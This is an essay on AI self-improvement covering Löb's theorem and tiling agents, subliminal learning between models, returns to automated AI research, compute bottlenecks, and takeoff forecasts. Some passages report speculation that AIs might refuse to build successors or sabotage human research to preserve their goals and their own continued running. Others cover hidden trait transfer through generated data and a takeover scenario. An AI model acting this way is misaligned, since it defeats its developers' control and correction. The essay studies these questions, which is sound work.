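*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. "Tiling" means that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

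Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to build agent B, which would think faster but have the same axioms and follow the same rule.

1. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because B will think of things that A hasn't.
2. A does know that B will act only after proving that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that B's actions really will be safe, A has to prove that whatever B proves is true.
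4. Since B has the same axioms, A would have to prove that whatever A itself can prove is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent agent can prove that all its own proofs are correct. If a system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself, even if the statement is false. An agent that could prove all its own proofs correct could therefore also prove that 2 + 2 = 5, or that any action is safe.

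A can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, because A's axioms may be strong enough to show that the weaker ones are reliable. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so an AI that is meant to improve itself would have weaker axioms in each generation. If A starts with a hundred extra axioms and each generation has to give one up, none are left after a hundred generations.

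Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, in which each agent in an endless line can justify switching on the next without falling below a fixed level of strength. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reported that the results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for a good enough outcome instead of the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem, and proposed two that avoid it.

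Another approach replaces proof with probabilistic reasoning, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows that an agent that chooses its whole plan for every possible situation at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. The agent's earlier self knows what its later self will do, so it doesn't have to trust it.

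An agent that decides as it goes along is more realistic but harder to keep stable. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it will press red the other time with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from pressing red now and 10(1 − q) from pressing green. Red looks better whenever q is above two-thirds, so the agent can end up with $5 instead of $10, and an agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself.

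To prove that the step-by-step agent is stable, Demski and colleagues had to assume that it never faces such traps, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable". They think the theory is far from giving practical advice, but it does show that access to the source code could not by itself guarantee stable goals.

### A successor that someone has to train

Language models act without needing proofs, so they avoid Löb's problem. But they also can't do much of what the old argument required. An AI that trains a successor chooses data and rewards rather than copying its goals into the new weights, and training produces a model that does well on that data and those rewards.

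In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the easier cases, because an AI that couldn't fully rewrite its own goals couldn't fully resist its programmers' changes either. He listed an AI whose thoughts people can't observe among the harder cases, because it could probably hide unfriendly ones. Today's networks fit both descriptions, since they are opaque to themselves and to people.

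The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), first posted in 2023, that if people have reason to fear building an AI more capable than themselves, because they don't know how to give it their goals, then an AI has the same reason to fear building its successor. Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand, and his argument requires only that the AI act as though it had goals and plans.

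Suppose an AI that makes paper clips wants to build a more capable successor. It could give the successor a copy of its own reward. But if that reward counts only the clips each system makes itself, the two will compete for steel, and the successor will be the stronger competitor. The original could instead have both systems share a single reward for all the clips they make.

Even then, training might give them different goals. The original might have learned to value bending metal into clips, because that earned reward during its training. The successor might discover that casting clips in a mould is faster and learn to value casting. It would then do better on the shared reward, but the original would consider the metal wasted because it values bending clips, not casting them.

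Researchers have observed this kind of mistake in a much simpler system. They trained an AI to open chests with keys in a game that always had more chests than keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys as well as chests.

Retraining itself in small steps wouldn't necessarily protect an AI from this. If one step accidentally changed its goals, the new version would try to keep the new goals, just as the old version would have tried to keep the original ones. Salib pointed this out in a shorter version of his paper posted on a forum.

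### Would it refuse?

Salib considered three abilities that an AI might acquire: improving AI, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor (giving it the right goals). He thought recognising the danger would come first and aligning a successor last, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody had solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while around human level, at least if the AIs could influence it.

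AI progress has not levelled off so far, although AI hasn't yet matched people at every kind of mental work. Agents at Anthropic and OpenAI help build new models when users ask, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with Luna. Salib reported that GPT-4 could already explain the danger of one AI building another. But an AI can explain that danger without having long-term goals to protect. A model that has learned to complete the task it is given may have no preference about which models exist next year.

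Salib's argument concerns agents that pursue their own goals. It excludes tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, though he warned that attempts to build such tools deserve close scrutiny. This exclusion doesn't undermine his argument but makes it less reassuring, because much of the improvement so far comes from people giving AI the work. Companies also choose which models to use, so if one model refused to build its successor and another agreed, the company would probably use the one that agreed.

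Rivalry could push even a reluctant AI to continue, because if other AIs are improving, standing still may endanger its goals more than taking a chance on a successor. Salib thought that AIs might cooperate better than people do, because there would be few of them at first, copies of the same AI could predict one another, and some might be able to prove their intentions by showing their code. He acknowledged that this last idea depends on other AIs being able to understand the relevant code, which would be hard with trained weights. Self-improvement would also slow down if AIs sabotaged human research to prevent better models, which Salib suggested they might do partly because people stop running old ones.

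Some improvements don't put goals at much risk. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, did the same arithmetic in less time. An AI that wanted to keep its goals could accept many such changes and still refuse to train a successor. Salib granted that running on better hardware was a relatively low-risk improvement, though he thought a very large increase in speed might change what an AI valued.

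An AI could also solve the alignment problem before it built anything more capable than itself. Anthropic's agents have already worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and a good answer could help an AI control its successor as well as helping people control AI. The old argument would then apply again, and the AI could improve itself without losing its goals. Salib thought this was less alarming than it sounds if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, because people can already improve AI and so would probably have solved alignment too.

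*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still predicts that AIs will improve themselves if they can. It suggests that they might learn to edit their weights or design a more comprehensible kind of AI. Either would produce something like the readable mind that the early plans called for, but neither has happened yet.

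### Preferences hidden in numbers

An AI can pass some of its traits to a successor through the data it generates, whether or not it intends to. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the data seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment at the University of Zurich. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered its 30,000 answers and trained a "student", which started as an identical copy of the teacher's underlying model, on 10,000 of them. The student never saw the instruction. A control student trained on numbers from a model without it.

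In the most striking case, the teacher's instruction concerned Donald Trump. When the researchers later asked about favourite politicians, the student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Such preferences were hard to detect in the teachers' numbers. In a check on data from a teacher with a preference for pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish that teacher's numbers from ordinary ones.

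The effect was generally weaker after training on chess moves than after training on numbers, and another model, Ministral-8B, hardly changed. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A small change to those weights gives the teacher a preference for owls and also slightly alters the numbers it generates. Training the student to imitate those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction, so it picks up some of the preference. In a model with different starting weights, the change that reproduces the numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

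Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared base matters. They used small models called Pythia, trained students under many different settings, and counted how often a student came to favour the target animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
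|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

So the effect can occur without a shared base, but it is much weaker. Other experiments gave roughly similar results. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on numbers from a Qwen model that preferred cats named cats in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another family of models.

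Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is between identical models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. With one LoRA setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without any instruction. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference while training all the weights of a Pythia model.

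These experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and a favourite animal is very different from a plan for the future. At best, the effect would be an unreliable tool for an AI that wanted to preserve its goals. The greater worry is that a company could pass on a trait by accident, even after removing every visible trace of it from the training data. Pretraining each successor from new starting weights would probably make traits less likely to pass through numbers. It might not help much with ordinary text, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which preferences passed between different families of models through filtered prose.

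### Small errors over many generations

Anthropic warned in 2026 that rare misalignment could compound as AI systems build their successors. Suppose a model misbehaves on one task in 1,000, and the fault becomes 1.5 times as common with each generation. After ten generations, the model would misbehave on about 5.8% of tasks (0.1% × 1.5¹⁰). If testing and retraining also halve the rate each generation, it falls by a quarter each time (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75), and the fault gradually disappears. The outcome depends on whether people find and fix faults faster than training spreads them.

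The tests can fail too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows mathematically that a system's true quality can decline because a test differs from the goal behind it, even if the system never changes its goals. It also finds that no general guarantee of reliability and progress is possible when self-improvement is unlimited, but that designers can recover such guarantees by limiting it.

The difficulty grows if the AI also writes the tests or decides which successor to keep. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that people would then have to recheck their safety guarantees after every change to the improvement process. The survey cites a study in which measures of alignment shifted over a short series of updates. What happens over a long series is still unknown.

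## Will AI research done by AI speed itself up?

In LOGI, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a ladder but had no way to measure the gaps between the rungs. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the problem as one about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get better algorithms, faster chips or more chips, which give it more thinking power. He called these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether they would be large enough to keep the process going.

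He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. The number k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1, but dies out if k is 0.5, just as self-improvement does when each change leads to only half of another on average.

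Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons in it doubled every two minutes. The reaction grew this slowly because it relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that appear late, when fragments of split atoms decay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. An AI that can rewrite its software or rent more computers can start the next round of improvement at once, but one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them.

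Yudkowsky used k to describe three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain, so an AI's returns might grow only with the logarithm of its effort. If it puts in 1,000 units of work, it gets back 6.908. Adding those to its effort raises the return only to 6.915, and it hardly changes after that.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more work in an economy that already grows exponentially, and no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

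Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion was plausible for two reasons. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not seem to become exponentially harder to improve. And, as he had argued in LOGI, people built up science without improving their own brains, whereas an AI could improve its own. He called his summary of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", and even a better version would be little evidence of how many improvements are left to find in AI algorithms. He wanted people to write down their assumptions about returns as curves, so that they could use historical evidence to rule some out.

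### The returns parameter

Forecasters now mostly use a formula adapted from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work.
- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others.
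- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.
- c is a constant that sets the overall speed.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the simplest assumption is that R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as A grows only if λ is greater than β.

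Suppose β is 0.5. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same effort produces progress only 0.71 times as fast (2^−0.5), but the effort also doubles. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6), which more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Progress is then 1.07 times as fast as before, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 0.93 times as long. If λ is 0.4, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.32 times as fast, which is too little to make up for the harder ideas, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.07 times as long.

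The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. It is 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the slowing one, and the boundary between them is 1. Over the long run, software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so people can check r against history.

The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a sixfold annual gain, which is a doubling about every 4.6 months. To meet that assumption, automation would have to make research four or five times faster at the start.

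| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 1.07 times as long | the same | 0.93 times as long |
| Time for 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | 13.9 months | 10 months | 7.5 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (1 million-fold) | 42 months | 20 months | 11 months |

Whether r is above 1 makes little difference at first. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes less than twice as long with r at 0.8 as with r at 1.2, and the initial speed of automated research could easily matter more. The difference becomes large later. With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 15 months, which is impossible, so r has to fall as algorithms approach whatever limits they have.

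The formula leaves out the need for chips and the time spent waiting for training runs. It treats a doubling in efficiency as a doubling in research effort, although twice as many mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one good researcher would. It also assumes full automation from the start, whereas companies are automating research piece by piece.

### Estimates of r

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, started from the computer vision figure. He raised it because AI also improves in ways that training efficiency doesn't capture, and lowered it because automation would add researchers without adding chips. His best guess was 1.2,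 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

That range runs from a clear slowdown to a very rapid acceleration. Davidson and a colleague used it to forecast what would follow full automation. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would.

The underlying data are weak. Nobody has a good count of the research effort behind a field, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of people publishing in it. The gains in efficiency are also hard to attribute. If a field's efficiency doubled ten times while research effort doubled eight times, r is 1.25. But if three of those ten doublings appeared only because training runs got bigger, research produced seven, and r is 0.875. Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer suggests that the error from crediting such gains to research could be large.

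Past returns may also have come from a source that is running out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Companies can't keep filtering the same internet for ever, and Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI can replace it. But they mention AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do much of the work of improving data, by training models on different data and seeing which does best.

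### Not enough chips

The main objection to a runaway process is that every such test uses chips. An AI company could soon have the equivalent of a million researchers, but they would all be waiting for the same computers. In June, Anthropic included the condition "given enough compute" in its description of an AI that develops its own successor.

In Tadepalli's formula, progress depends on L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is AI labour and K is chips. If K stays fixed and L grows with A, research effort grows only with A^0.55. In the accelerating example, this lowers the effective λ from 0.6 to 0.33 and r from 1.2 to 0.66, so each doubling of A takes 1.12 times as long as the one before.

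That formula still lets unlimited labour produce unlimited progress. A stricter version has a ceiling, because beyond some point no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Below 1 there is, and the table shows where it lies if labour and chips start out equally important and the number of chips doesn't change:

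| Elasticity | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.67 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used figures on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted research compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest current models, the elasticity fell to around zero, which would mean that extra labour hardly helps.

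Data from four companies over ten years can't settle this, especially since the labour was human. But the contrast between the two results suggests that the main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so if small models are enough, a company with the same chips can run more experiments every month. The supply of experiments then grows along with A, and r stays close to its original value. If an idea has to be tried at nearly full size, and full size keeps increasing, most of that benefit disappears. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, which is evidence that small experiments can mislead.

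Advocates of fast progress also reply that better researchers waste less compute, because they choose more informative experiments, notice bugs before launching a job, and stop hopeless runs early. This is probably right, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents are already good at debugging. The savings could be large, especially in a laboratory that now wastes much of its compute, but they can't exceed the amount wasted.

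### The work that people still do

Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest taking as long as before:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times as fast that share becomes. If AI automates 90% of AI research and does that part instantly, the remaining 10% still takes a tenth of the original time, so research becomes at most ten times as fast. If the automated part is only ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 5.3 times as fast.

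Even if research consisted entirely of writing code, automating 80% of it could make research at most five times as fast. This limit comes from Amdahl's law, which assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before. But when AI takes over coding, the people who used to code can help with the remaining work and split up some of it. For example, they can divide the review of 50 experiments among themselves, but most of the work of deciding on a company's next big training run can't be divided this way.

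The ceiling on the speedup also rises quickly as automation nears completion, from tenfold at 90% to a hundredfold at 99%, and full automation removes it. So a long period of modest speedups could be followed by a sharp acceleration if AI eventually learns the last few tasks, which Epoch's trials suggest will include judging results.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Cotra's summary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, measured on the company's internal index. METR thought that various causes might have started the acceleration, but that AI was now probably most of the reason it continued.

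Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and was giving a personal opinion. She argued that AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute, and compute was not growing any faster. If algorithms supply 56% of normal progress, they have to improve about 2.8 times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.
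2. Better algorithms in turn come from labour and from compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. The company has been using up the easier ideas faster for several months, so it needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guessed about 10 times.

She compared this to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, which is consistent with this, though METR's own trial is a reason to be careful with self-reported productivity. The estimate also assumes that only labour increased. If compute for experiments also rose quickly, as Tadepalli argues, a much smaller increase in labour would explain the same result.

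Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used the finding to reassess the feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He concluded that more capable AI supplied much more labour than he had expected. He changed his mind only slightly about whether labour can get around a shortage of chips. A twofold speedup counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace.

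The elasticity table leads to the same conclusion. If algorithms are improving 2.8 times as fast with the same chips, the elasticity can't be 0.5, which would cap the speedup at 2 times. It could still be 0.67, which would cap the speedup at 4 times. Davidson thought that the new evidence made an intelligence explosion more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

Reinforcement learning may be a simpler explanation for the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, compares the companies' models on Epoch's public capabilities index. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credits AI coding agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't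 speed up similarly until late 2025. So perhaps each company got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later.

METR agrees that other causes probably contributed in late 2025, but the parts that Anthropic redacted include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. The next year should help to distinguish between the explanations, because a one-off boost would leave Anthropic's progress fast but steady, while a strong feedback loop would make it keep accelerating.

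Those two are hard to tell apart from the curves so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve, including one that becomes infinite on a particular date, fit four measures of capability. Three measures showed clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit these best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models, but several curves that keep bending upwards fit nearly as well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

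### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI released data on a different part of AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI calls loss "log-perplexity".

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss of 13 of these models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in compute would not explain this change, because by the scaling law it should make loss fall more and more slowly.

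*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports 0.732 for an unreleased model. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

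Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months at the new rate, compared with one and a half to nearly two and a half years at the old rate.

AI may have helped produce the drop, but the data can't show whether it did. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That is a forecast, so it gives little support to the idea that AI caused the change in early 2026.

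gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers an explanation without any feedback loop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. If the company finally solved its problems, it could apply all the ideas that people had developed in the meantime and also use computing power that had been standing ready. This would make loss fall quickly for several months. gw criticised METR for leaving this possibility out of its analysis, and called it the hypothesis to beat.

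That explanation seems right to me as a starting point, because it accounts for both the long flat stretch and the drop. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The sevenfold acceleration is less remarkable because the earlier rate was unusually low.

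The measurement could also be wrong. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact, and that OpenAI admitted its test sample was small. Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the later models' loss looks too high. This could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerated the factor of seven, but it could hardly have caused the drop in 2026, because the change came long before.

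Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which did the most to improve OpenAI's models during those flat years. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that AI's abilities are growing seven times as fast. Nobody can use the loss curve to predict future abilities, either. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

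### 2027 or 2040?

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the group's forecasts only slightly. Its preferred method was to estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers, then extrapolate the amount by which that speedup exceeds 1. If that amount doubles every six months, for example, a speedup of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

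Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

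METR's report was the main reason. METR thought progress at Anthropic could be 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, with a central estimate of 2. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Cotra observed that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

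The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on one company's index and on evidence that outsiders can't see. If nostalgebraist is right, much of the acceleration is a one-time boost and the extrapolation fails. Even if AI is the cause, the forecast holds only if the acceleration continues until people are no longer required. A shortage of chips and the last few human tasks would slow it most as that point approaches.

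Erdil, who worked on Epoch's estimates of r, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Kokotajlo published in late November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They counted only an explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

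Erdil has argued for several years that ideas and compute for experiments have to grow together, so AI labour alone can't keep research accelerating. He also thinks people underestimate how many abilities full automation requires, because the things humans find easy are often the hardest to automate. He still expects AI to progress, and in the debate he predicted that within a year it would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The two men agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart.

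The dates 2027 and 2040 refer to different things, so the gap between them shows less disagreement than it seems to. An AI could surpass the best AI researchers years before AI could do every job. The main disagreement is about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to automating the other jobs, which depends on returns and bottlenecks that nobody has measured well. Davidson, whose position is between theirs, says he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be, but that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without one.

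In 2022, Christiano expected AI to speed up research over years, but he now thinks this could happen very quickly. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that without any slowdown, there was a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

### Hours, weeks or months?

In the Plan, Yudkowsky expected an AI to get from human level to advanced nanotechnology in about two days, or a couple of weeks at most. His 2013 example of an explosion was nearly as fast. The AI would improve its software until it could work out how proteins fold. It would then email DNA designs to laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but it was a specialised network that could not improve itself, and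 no explosion followed.

Today's forecasters usually think in months or years, partly because large training runs take time. gw gives outside estimates of three to four months for the biggest, so a company running them one after another could complete only three or four per year. In Yudkowsky's comparison, these runs are the delayed neutrons. Small experiments and changes to scaffolds take hours or days and could keep progress going between the big runs.

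More efficient software would also shorten training. If the software became 100 times as efficient, the company could repeat a 100-day run in one day and get the same model. So far, companies have generally preferred to use these gains to train a better model in about the same time.

The returns formula gives a rough estimate of how much research labour the old time scale would require. If r is 1.2 and the software has to become 1,000 times as efficient in two weeks, the first doubling has to take less than two days. The software would therefore have to start out improving about 75 times as fast as the sixfold annual rate. If the number of chips is fixed, and labour and chips are equally important, that requires more than 5,000 times as much research labour. Doing it in one day would require about a million times as much.

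## Can one project pull far ahead by improving itself?

A takeoff can be fast without being local, meaning that no single project pulls far ahead of the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length in their 2008 debate about whether a takeoff would be local. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everyone else, and Hanson thought this very unlikely.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools to help it make better tools. It keeps nearly all of them to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. A few years later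 he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools didn't quickly lead to still better tools, whereas he expected an AI's improved code to lead quickly to further improvements. He also expected those improvements to stay within the project that made them, because in 2008 nearly every AI project had its own design. A programmer could get data for a new AI, but not knowledge that another AI had learned. If two AIs each saw an apple for the first time, they would form separate concepts of it, and their thoughts would in effect be "written in a different language". Improved code would be just as hard to pass on. Yudkowsky allowed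 that AIs capable of AI research could trade general insights, but he expected the takeoff to start before there were many such AIs.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and then converge, after which people can share parts. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its few most important features, from its content, the many small features that fill it. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share that content, the whole industry can grow very fast without one project getting far ahead. A runaway project would need a long series of powerful insights about architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights might separate the AI of the time from a superhuman one, and that perhaps only one or two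 of them would be really important.

Even if AIs traded every improvement with each other, that would not necessarily protect people. Yudkowsky argued that human brains could use almost none of the improvements, so humanity would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology.

### What spreads

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, and their developers copy one another's refinements. In 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 reused much of the architecture of DeepSeek's V3. In February 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5 with a form of attention that needs less computation, which DeepSeek had published a few months earlier.

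Secrecy has slowed the spread of ideas between projects but hasn't stopped it. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 and did not explain how it had trained them. DeepSeek published a working method four months later. By the end of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. The best scores on that index have risen by 14 points per year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Reasoning was one of the most valuable ideas of recent years, and it gave OpenAI a lead of about half a year.

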